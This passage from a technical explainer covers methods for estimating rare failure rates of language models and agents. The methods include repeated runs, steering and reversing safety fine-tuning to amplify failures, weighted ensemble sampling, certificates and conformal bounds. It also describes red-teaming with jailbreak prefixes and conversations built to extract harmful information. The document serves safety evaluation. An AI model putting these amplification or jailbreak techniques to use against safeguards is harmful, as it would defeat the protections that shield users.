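The 95% upper bound after a clean test is therefore about 3/m, whatever k is. A clean test of 100 prompts with 1,000 runs each bounds θ at 3%. Treating the 100,000 runs as independent would give 0.003%, which is a thousand times too low if the failures come from a few prompts that always fail.

Repeated runs can still improve an estimate when new prompts are expensive. For the airline, each new input might need a realistic booking record and a conversation history. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as running and judging one reply, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

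k = √(c × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var(p(x))).

In the airline example, where 0.1% of inputs fail 1 time in 50 and 9.9% fail 1 time in 10,000, the ratio of the two quantities under the root is about 74. If a new prompt costs as much as a run (c = 1), about nine runs per prompt are best. Ten runs per prompt give about as much information as nine independent tests per prompt, but a thousand give only as much as about 70, because repeated runs improve the estimate of p(x) only for the prompt being run.

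Testers seldom know this ratio beforehand, and when failures are rare a small pilot study won't reveal it. A sensible plan is to run as many different prompts as the budget allows, once each, and then rerun the ones that fail. If a failure recurs almost every time, it depends on the input, and developers can study what is special about that input. If it recurs 1 time in 50, they will need many runs to tell whether a repair has worked. It also makes sense to run a prompt many times when that exact prompt matters, such as a request that thousands of customers send in the same form by clicking a button on the website.

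### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test models repeatedly report two different success rates. Let s = 1 − p(x) be the chance that one run on a task succeeds. The probability of succeeding at least once in k independent tries, which papers write as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The probability of succeeding in all k tries, written pass^k, is

sᵏ.

For a benchmark, researchers average each quantity over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. If another agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both figures are 90%. The two agents have the same average success rate, and so the same θ, but they suit different uses. The first agent can try again when a reliable check, such as a test suite for code, detects a failure. Customers can learn which tasks not to give the second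 agent.

Both studies below count complete tasks or questions. Neither samples them from the deployment distribution of any product, so the results describe how models vary but do not give a value of θ for real use.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, in which they change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times at temperature zero. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each task's instructions, reformatted the data that tools returned, and made some tool calls fail.

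They score the consistency of an agent's results on one task as

(2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of the five runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.36, and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. In an earlier version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave every task without a unanimous result a score of zero. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the researchers maintain, uses the corrected formula. They also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file or on public websites.

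In the tracker's latest results, consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if its five runs split 4–1 on about one task in five and agreed on the rest, and 0.55 if they split 4–1 on about seven tasks in ten. Accuracy has risen much faster than reliability over the 24 months. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

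An agent can have a high consistency score while failing most tasks. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15, because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their own explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

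Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on each task half the time should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because so few runs often produce a lopsided mix of successes and failures by chance. Five runs also provide little information about rare failures. An agent that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

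Temperature settings complicate comparisons between models. The reasoning models in the study do not let users set the temperature, so their runs include ordinary sampling. The other models ran at temperature zero, and their variation comes from numerical differences like those that Thinking Machines Lab found. Rabanser and colleagues add that testing at zero may overstate how reliable agents would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

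Paraphrasing the instructions affected some models much more than others. The tracker divides an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original instructions and caps the result at 1. The results range from 0.76 to 0.96. The ratio stays at 1 if a new wording breaks ten tasks and repairs ten others, so it sets no limit on how much p(x) changes for a single task, and p(x) changed a lot in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

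*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with variants of a question. Google published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 questions, grouped in families of four closely related ones. All are meant to be easy for people. One task, for example, is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success was enough, they reached 100%.

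These models could therefore answer every family of questions, yet they failed somewhere in about one family in seven. If all their mistakes had been in a few families, with every answer there wrong, the strict score would have stayed at 96% to 98%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on questions about text and symbols.

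The questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 2% to 4% error rate would therefore probably be lower on everyday questions. It may also fall quickly, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark in six months.

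### Small errors in long tasks

An agent's task may take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as looking up a booking, comparing fares or editing a file. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance that an agent completes a task follows the same formula as the chance of a series of clean tests, with steps in place of tests. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps, it completes the task 90% of the time. To complete a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

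Real agents can do much better than this calculation suggests, because many mistakes can be corrected. A programming agent that writes a faulty line may see an error message and fix it. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any damage, the effective error rate per step is ε(1 − r). For the 100-step task with mistakes in 1% of steps, repairing nine in ten raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. An agent that can recognise a failed task can also start again. With a 37% chance per attempt, it succeeds at least once in five independent attempts about 90% of the time.

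Agents already seem to recover well from failing tools. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool and login errors with a probability of 20%. If that probability applied to each call, a task with ten calls would have an 89% chance of at least one error. Yet 12 of the 15 agents in the tracker kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy.

When a tool fails, the agent usually gets an error message, but a wrong refund amount looks the same to it as a correct one. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks. Some actions also can't be undone. If the agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight and the airline sells the seat, the agent can't get the seat back, even if it notices the mistake two steps later.

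The independence assumption can fail as well. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps, a 100-step task contains one mistake on average. If the mistakes are spread at random, 63% of tasks contain at least one. If they all occur in one task in ten, perhaps because those bookings have corrupted records, the other 90% of tasks succeed without the agent having to recover from a mistake. An early mistake can also cause later ones, since everything the agent has written becomes part of its input.

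The same per-step error rate can therefore occur with very different rates of failed tasks. Testers who care about completed tasks should draw whole tasks from D, let the agent finish each one, including any recovery from errors, and judge both the final result and any irreversible damage along the way.

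## Estimating rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Suppose customers send the airline's assistant the same refund question 100,000 times a day by clicking a button on its website. If p(x), the chance that a reply contains a false promise, is 0.00001, these replies contain about one false promise a day. Estimating p(x) to within about 10% by direct sampling takes roughly 10 million replies. Several methods from 2026 aim to use far fewer. Most deliberately make the model fail more often, then correct the estimate for the change.

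### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses two models. The real model gives output o with probability P(o). The testers also have a changed model, which fails more often and gives the same output with probability Q(o). With B(x, o) marking failures as before,

p(x) = Σ P(o) B(x, o) = Σ Q(o) × (P(o)/Q(o)) × B(x, o),

summed over all outputs. The last expression is an average over outputs of the changed model. The testers can therefore draw n outputs from the changed model, give each failure the weight w = P(o)/Q(o), add up these weights and divide by n. If the changed model writes a certain false promise 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute both P(o) and Q(o).

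The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged, so this holds for any changed model that can produce every failure the real model can. A poor choice among these models increases the variance.

A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separates two sources of that variance. Let r be the share of the changed model's outputs that fail. Let V be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p(x), is then

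√((1 − r + V)/(rn)).

In the ideal case, the changed model raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Suppose it makes a false promise in 10% of its replies, and writes each such promise exactly 10,000 times as often as the real model. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0001, and V is 0. In 1,000 replies the testers see about 100 failures, so their estimate is about 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001. Its relative error is √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. The formula also covers direct sampling, where r = p(x), V = 0, and a 10% relative error requires 10 million replies.

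Real weights vary, and if V is 9, the error with the same 1,000 replies rises to 31%. Long outputs make the problem worse because small differences in token probability multiply. If the changed model gives each token of a 100-token failure a probability 10% lower than the real model does, the weight of that output is 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000.

### Steering the model towards failure

Angell and colleagues build the changed model by steering, which alters the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. A larger multiple produces more failures but makes the changed model less like the real one.

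Two adjustments keep the steered model close to the real one. The first is to blend their probabilities at each token, so that any token the real model could choose remains possible. If the real model has a 10% share of the blend, its probability for a token is at most ten times the blended one, although the product of these ratios over 100 tokens could still be enormous. The second is to switch to the real model after a set number of tokens. The two probabilities are identical from then on, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

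The researchers choose the strength of steering, the blend and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. They generate trial answers under randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones according to how often the real model would give them, and pick the settings that make these weighted answers most probable. They choose the settings using 10% of their 313 harmful requests and apply them to all 313.

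With 1,000 steered answers per request, most estimates agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts on small sets of leading questions, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour. However, the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it gives little evidence of accuracy far below 1 in 10,000, including for the estimates near 10⁻⁷ in the rewording experiment.

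### Reversing the safety training

Developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes how to make the failure common again by reversing that change. Its main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret passwords in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can reveal something about the secret. This failure is rare enough that 2,000 outputs typically contain none.

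The amplifying step works on each token u in turn. It takes the model from before the fine-tuning and adds a multiple α of the difference that the fine-tuning made:

log Pα(u) = log P_before(u) + α(log P_before(u) − log P_after(u)) − c,

where c is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the model before fine-tuning, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. Suppose the model has to choose between a safe and an unsafe token, and fine-tuning cut the unsafe one from 1% to 0.1%. The odds fell about tenfold, so each further unit of α multiplies them by about ten. The unsafe token has a probability of about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

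In the locating step, the researchers choose a value of α at which to measure. In these experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate rose in nearly a straight line as α increased, then levelled off once most outputs failed. The researchers want a point near the top of the straight part, and they look for it without labelling any outputs. They draw 128 outputs at each of 13 to 23 values of α and measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those at α = 0. The shape of the curve of this distance against α indicates where the levelling off begins.

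In the estimating step, they label 1,024 new outputs at the chosen α. In the password example, α was 4.5 and 124 outputs (12%) failed. They also use these failures to calculate the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of the sampled failures' log-probabilities. Each output's slope is calculated from its token probabilities.

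The last part is extrapolation. If the slope were 1.6, for example, going back 5.5 units from α = 4.5 to the fine-tuned model would multiply the failure rate by e^(−8.8), giving an estimate of about 2 in 100,000. Distance magnifies any error in the slope, so a slope 10% too low would make the estimate 2.4 times too high.

Across 41 combinations of task and model version, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. The failure rates were as low as about 1 in 100,000, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. The tests covered only short pieces of code from one model, and only cases with at least five failures in the direct count.

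Reichherzer and colleagues built on an earlier method called logit-path extrapolation. It mixes a model's token scores with those of a less safe variant, measures the failure rate at several mixtures, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those rates. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, the less safe variant was a copy that could not refuse requests. The task was to take harmful requests that the model had not answered in 100 tries and identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs. This tests ranking, and a method can rank requests well while getting their probabilities wrong. In experiments by Reichherzer and colleagues with equal numbers of labels, a line through four points had a median error of a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for their single batch.

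Yang and colleagues change the model more thoroughly, by training a copy of it to fail. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, rewards the copy for a score that tends to rise with failure, such as the probability of a forbidden word, and penalises it for diverging from the original. They tested it on artificial events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately another way, such as a given token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens.

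For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 samples from a trained copy of GPT-2 Small gave estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs. For tokens between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, direct sampling took on average over 800 times as much computing as this method, even counting the training. For more common events, the training took more computing than it saved. The method needed more than twice as much computing as direct sampling to estimate how often three given words appeared in order, which happened in about 1 in 10,000 texts.

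### Working with the original model

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged and spends more computation on promising partial outputs. Like splitting, it approaches a rare event in stages. Physicists developed it to simulate molecules, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text.

Suppose the airline's testers start 1,000 replies to the refund question, each with a weight of 0.001. After 20 tokens, 990 replies are ordinary refusals so far, and ten have begun to discuss an exception. The testers redraw 500 replies from each group, keeping each group's total weight the same. The ordinary group has a total weight of 0.99, so each of its 500 copies has a weight of 0.00198. The unusual group has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.00002. The real model then continues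 every copy separately. If 25 of the unusual replies end in a false promise and none of the others do, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or 0.0005.

The redrawing does not bias the estimate, however the testers form the groups, because it leaves each partial reply's total weight unchanged on average. Grouping partial replies that have a similar chance of failing reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues group the replies by the model's activations early on, when the text reveals little, and later by the judge's score for the text so far.

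In one test, a small story-writing model had a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version's average estimate was within 1% of the direct estimate. Estimates from single runs were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, so it would need about twice as many samples to be as accurate. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than direct sampling, as did the steering method of Angell and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000.

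The results were better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, although those failures were less rare, with rates between 0.25% and 4%. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues report in most detail, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for steering.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output is a revision of the one before. The method needs a graded score, such as how hard a text is to read. It starts with one output, cuts it at a random point and has the real model write a new ending. The new version usually replaces the old one if its score is higher, but only sometimes if its score is lower. After many steps, outputs appear in proportion to P(o) × e^(s × score), where P(o) is the model's probability of producing output o and s sets how strongly the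 chain favours high scores. The researchers know the exponential factor up to a constant, so they can correct for it. They run chains with several values of s and combine the results with a formula from computational chemistry, which also estimates the unknown constants.

Dorman and colleagues asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, their chains reached levels of difficulty that never occurred in 4.2 million directly sampled texts. Some of the hardest texts consisted largely of the syllable "ru", repeated dozens of times. The researchers discarded chains that had not settled and compared the results with those from half as many steps. Some of the estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers treat them as correct only to the order of magnitude.

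Yang and colleagues tried the Markov chain on their single-token events, using about 1.4 times the computation of their own method. The chain estimated moderately rare events accurately but never produced an event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's small revisions, which rarely turn one kind of output into an entirely different one.

### What access each method needs

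| Method | Access to the model | What else testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs | Nothing |
| Steering | Activations and token probabilities | Safe and unsafe examples |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | All token probabilities, before and after fine-tuning | A fine-tuning step that made the failure rarer |
| Logit-path extrapolation | All token probabilities | A less safe variant with the same vocabulary |
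| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | A substitute score to train on |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuations of partial outputs, and activations for the best version | A judge that can score partial outputs |
| Markov chain | Continuations of partial outputs | A graded score |

A company that trains its own model has all of this. If the airline rents a model over the internet, it may have only the outputs. It could still use weighted ensemble sampling with the judge's score or the Markov chain, provided the service lets customers supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. Many failures have no obvious graded score. A reply either promises a refund or does not, so the testers would need some measure of how close a harmless reply came to promising one.

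### Failures that the changed model rarely writes

So far, the airline's changed model has raised the probability of every false promise by the same factor. Now suppose that the assistant makes false promises in two ways. It says outright that a refund is on its way with probability 0.00001, and it gives a wrong deadline for applying, the mistake in the Air Canada case, with probability 0.00009. The true p(x) is therefore 0.0001. The changed model makes outright promises in 10% of its replies, but gives a wrong deadline in only one reply in a million.

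A sample of 1,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of containing no wrong deadline. In that case, the testers see about 100 outright promises, all with the same weight, and report an estimate of 0.00001 with a standard error of about 10% of that value. The estimate is ten times too low because the sample contains no wrong deadlines.

The estimate is still unbiased. A wrong deadline has a weight of 0.00009/0.000001, or 90, so a single one raises the estimate to about 0.09, which is 900 times too high. This happens in about one run in a thousand, and those runs bring the average over many runs up to 0.0001. The true standard error is nearly 30 times p(x), but the testers cannot calculate it from a sample that contains only outright promises.

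Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of this. In one programming task, the direct count was 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. The importance-sampling estimate from the amplified model was 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. None of the 21 failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. The extrapolated estimate for the same task was only 31% too high.

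Extrapolation can also miss failures, because it takes its slope from the failures that the amplified model writes. In another task, the model had to convert a data file from one format to another. Fine-tuning had taught it to use a safe loading command, so reversing the fine-tuning brought back the unsafe one. But the fine-tuned model's failures in the direct counts used the safe command and handled an error wrongly. For one version of the model, the estimate from extrapolation was about eight times too low and the one from importance sampling was 24 times too low. For another version, the importance sampling estimate was 11 times too high, because a single failure with a large weight dominated it.

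Making failures even more common can still leave an estimate far too low. When Reichherzer and colleagues sampled three units of α beyond their usual point, most estimates remained good, but one was 283 times too low. At a slightly lower α, one output had supplied 99% of that estimate, but the new sample did not include it.

A change in the definition of failure can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a model wrote very toxic stories, then reused the samples for a broader definition under which failures were six to seven times as common. The steering estimate was 58% too low because the settings favoured the original kind of failure. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Weighted ensemble sampling can also miss failures that begin like ordinary replies, but it limits how much weight each reply can have. In the example with two groups, no reply can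 have more than twice the weight it would have in direct sampling, so one surprising failure can't raise the estimate 900-fold.

### Checking for missed failures

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², summed over the failures. It equals the number of failures if all weights are the same, and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. In the airline example it is 100 out of a possible 100. Yang and colleagues use this measure to guide training but warn that it can stay high no matter how many failures are missing from the sample.

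Another standard check is to average the weights of all outputs, including those that pass. The average should be close to 1, and a much lower value means the changed model rarely writes much of what the real model writes. This check can reveal a badly chosen model, but the wrong deadlines would shift the average by only 0.00009. Repeating the whole procedure doesn't help much either. Twenty runs with the same changed model have a 98% chance of containing no wrong deadline, and their estimates would then be close to each other but wrong.

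Comparing different methods is more useful, as long as they are likely to miss different things. In the programming task with 21 failures, extrapolation and importance sampling disagreed by a factor of about 100, which should have alerted anyone who looked at both. A second importance-sampling estimate, with a different degree of amplification, was 62 times too low but close to the first, so it would have been falsely reassuring.

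Testers can also use failures they already know about. They can take a false promise from a customer complaint, or write one themselves, and compute its probability under both models without drawing samples. An outright promise would have a weight of 0.0001 and a wrong deadline a weight of about 90, which shows that the changed model gives too little probability to wrong deadlines. This works only for kinds of failure that someone has seen or thought of.

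### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

None of these methods gives a useful upper confidence bound on p(x) without a further assumption. For importance sampling, this is because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 under both models, so a changed model that writes some outputs more often than the real one must write others less often. If the testers know nothing about where the failures are, the failures could be the outputs whose probability the change reduces by the largest factor. If those outputs have a total probability of 0.001 under the real model, the changed model writes them with a total probability of at most about 0.001, so 1,000 samples miss them all at least 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% may take 3,000 samples, as many as direct sampling needs.

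The intervals that come with these methods don't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate follows a bell curve when the number of samples is large enough, but nothing in a sample without the important failures shows that it is too small. Dorman and colleagues compute intervals by resampling their chains. These intervals measure how much the chains differ from each other, so they don't account for a kind of output that every chain misses.

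Testers can put an upper bound on p(x) if they can show that the changed model makes every failure at least 10,000 times as likely. Then p(x) is at most a ten-thousandth of the changed model's failure rate. With 100 failures in 1,000 samples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that rate is 11.7%, so p(x) is at most 1.17 in 100,000. The wrong deadlines violate the assumption, and testers are unlikely to discover this by sampling from the changed model.

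A lower bound requires no such assumption. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs, since otherwise its average would be higher than the true value. Testers who estimate p(x) at 0.00001 by importance sampling or weighted ensemble sampling can therefore be 95% confident that it is at least 0.0000005. This bound can justify holding back a release but not approving one, because p(x) could be much higher.

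The airline's testers can get an upper bound by also sampling replies from the real model. If 30,000 replies contain no false promise, p(x) is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence, whatever kinds of failure exist. This takes far fewer replies than the 10 million needed to measure p(x) directly, and the sample would probably have exposed the wrong deadlines.

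## Bounds and estimates over a defined distribution of prompts

An estimate of p(x) covers one prompt. To find a failure rate over many prompts, testers must specify which prompts they mean and how often each occurs. They seldom know the deployment distribution D well enough to write it down, but they can write a program that generates prompts at random. The program defines a distribution exactly, and anyone with a copy can draw any number of prompts from it. Some methods give a guaranteed bound on the failure rate over such a distribution. Others can estimate the rates of much rarer failures, but only by assuming something about how the system fails.

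### Certificates

A certificate is a confidence bound on the failure rate over an explicitly defined distribution of prompts. Testers draw prompts independently, run the system, label the outputs and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from the number of failures.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use certificates to measure whether a model's answer changes when only the demographic group in a question changes. They take prompts that are identical except for a word such as "woman" or "man", and put the same randomly drawn prefix in front of each. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a mixture of jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safeguards. An automatic detector compares the model's answers to all the prompts in the set, and each prefix counts as one test. The jailbreak prefixes led many models to give biased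 answers, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

A bound can also cover a distribution of non-adversarial prompts. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) write programs that generate questions about medicine and general knowledge, with natural noise in the prompts, and bound the probability that a model answers correctly.

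Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend certificates to conversations. They link questions that have similar meanings, and a program builds each conversation from these questions. The simplest version picks questions at random. Another follows the links, sometimes towards a harmful final question. A third tends to move closer to a harmful goal, such as instructions for a bomb, after the model answers, and to back away after the model refuses. A conversation counts as a failure if a judge model finds the harmful information in any reply.

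For the worst model, the certified lower bound reached 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. These figures apply to conversations designed to extract harmful information, not to ordinary use. In the version that reacts to the model, each model also gets different conversations, because its refusals affect what the program sends next.

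Sampling from a distribution covers more cases than a fixed benchmark. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a benchmark has 20 scripts of five questions each. Drawing each question from the same 100 gives 10 billion possible conversations, and a certificate bounds the average failure rate over all of them. Drawing new samples also makes the test harder to game. If the airline's testers write a program that combines openings, fares, travel dates and reasons into refund requests, they can draw 3,000 new ones after every repair. A run with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.1% over the program's requests, and the developers can't have tuned the assistant to those particular 3,000.

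*BEAVER* (2025), a verification program, replaces some of the sampling with calculation. For each prompt, it computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the answer satisfies a rule, and these limits are certain rather than statistical. One way to get such limits is to add up the probabilities of the outputs already checked and treat the rest as unknown. The program labels each prompt risky, safe, or, if the limits are too far apart to decide, open. The researchers then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from 300 prompts. Its upper end applies only to the share of prompts that the program would label risky. Some open prompts may also be risky, so an upper bound on the true share would have to count all of them as risky.

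As with repeated runs, the number of different prompts limits how tight the bound can be. Even if all 300 prompts had a failure probability of zero, the bound on the failure rate over the distribution would be about 1%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose the setting of a system's adjustable safeguard. Suppose a checking program gives each of the airline assistant's draft replies a suspicion score, and staff review every draft that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more false promises but takes more staff time. The airline wants a false promise to reach the customer in at most a share t of conversations.

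The testers label n past conversations, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold, they count the number k of false promises that would have got through. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ t.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next conversation is a failure. With 4,999 labelled conversations and a target of 1 in 1,000, up to four false promises may get through. The general method also works for losses between 0 and 1, provided that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

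The guarantee requires the labelled conversations and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from D satisfy this, but conversations from last winter may not if customers now ask about different things.

A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions can fail badly on another. In the 2026 study *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a model answers a question only if its stated confidence is high enough, and otherwise defers. The researchers chose thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, with an error limit of 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the limit by 1.3 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B exceeded it by 29.6, so it was wrong on about half of the questions it answered.

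A second limitation is that the conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the testers might have drawn, as well as over the next conversation. It does not bound the failure rate for the threshold they computed from the set they drew.

With 999 labelled conversations and a target of 1 in 1,000, no false promise in the sample may get through, so the testers set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. Averaged over many calibration sets, the rate of false promises that reach customers is then about 1 in 1,000. But suppose more than 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's drafts contain a false promise, and no two of these get the same score. Then a single calibration set gives a rate above the target whenever it contains none of the lowest-scoring false promises that together make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, which happens with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. To reduce that probability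 to 5%, the testers need 2,995 conversations, the same as the number of clean tests in the ordinary bound.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the average loss with measures that emphasise bad outcomes, such as the average loss among the worst 1% of replies. These measures suit an owner who cares more about a few very offensive replies than about many slightly rude ones, but they do not make rare failures easier to rule out. After 1,000 replies without a failure, failures with the maximum loss of 1 could still occur in 0.3% of replies. They would then make up three tenths of the worst 1% and add 0.3 to its average loss. Reducing that possible addition to 0.01 takes about 30,000 replies without a failure.

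*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting how many times someone could resubmit a prompt before the first unsafe answer. For each new prompt, the method gives a lower bound on this count, and the true count should fall below the bound for only a stated share of prompts, say 10%. Finding the true counts for calibration can take thousands of answers per prompt, so much of the paper is about how to divide a limited number of answers among the prompts. Lowering the share from 10% to 1 in 10,000 would again take at least about 10,000 calibration prompts.

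### The limit that remains

Any method that uses only labels on independent draws needs about as many draws as direct sampling. A system that fails on a share θ of the inputs can still pass all n tests, and the testers then have the same evidence as if it never failed. If the method reports a bound below θ whenever a system passes every test, it will be wrong about this system each time that happens. The chance of this is more than 5% unless n is at least about 3/θ.

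The requirement limits even ordinary claims. The study of deferral also used Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify thresholds for several small models and question sets. It certified a threshold for three pairs of model and question set at an error limit of 20%, but for none at 10%, even though Qwen2.5-14B's measured error rate on ARC was 8.1%. The bound has to allow for sampling error and for the researchers having tried several thresholds.

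Testers can sometimes do better if they know more than the labels, such as which inputs are likely to fail or what happens inside the model. How much they can trust the result then depends on that knowledge.

### Searching for inputs that fail

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how well such knowledge can replace sampling in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each input was a random string of tokens from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model, using greedy decoding, produced a particular token next.

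Each method could run a model 65,536 times to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In most cases, that many random samples would not include the event. Wu and Hilton got reference values by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens have an error of around 50%.

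Two of their methods use importance sampling, changing the distribution of inputs instead of the model. The first adjusts the probability of each token at each position using the gradient, which measures how fast the target token's score rises when the input changes slightly. If a token near the end of the input tends to raise that score, the method samples it more often and corrects for this with importance weights.

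This method treats the positions separately, so it can miss an event that happens only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second method starts from a complete input and replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to suggest replacements and a Markov chain rule to decide whether to accept them. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complicated interactions between tokens in larger models.

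Search of this kind is a form of red-teaming in which the testers also know how likely they were to draw each input. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can give an estimate if the testers can compute the required weights. But if the search never finds a failing input, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, need no failing input. They extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap should reach zero.

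The more elaborate method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the activations just before the model computes its token scores and splits them into two parts. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

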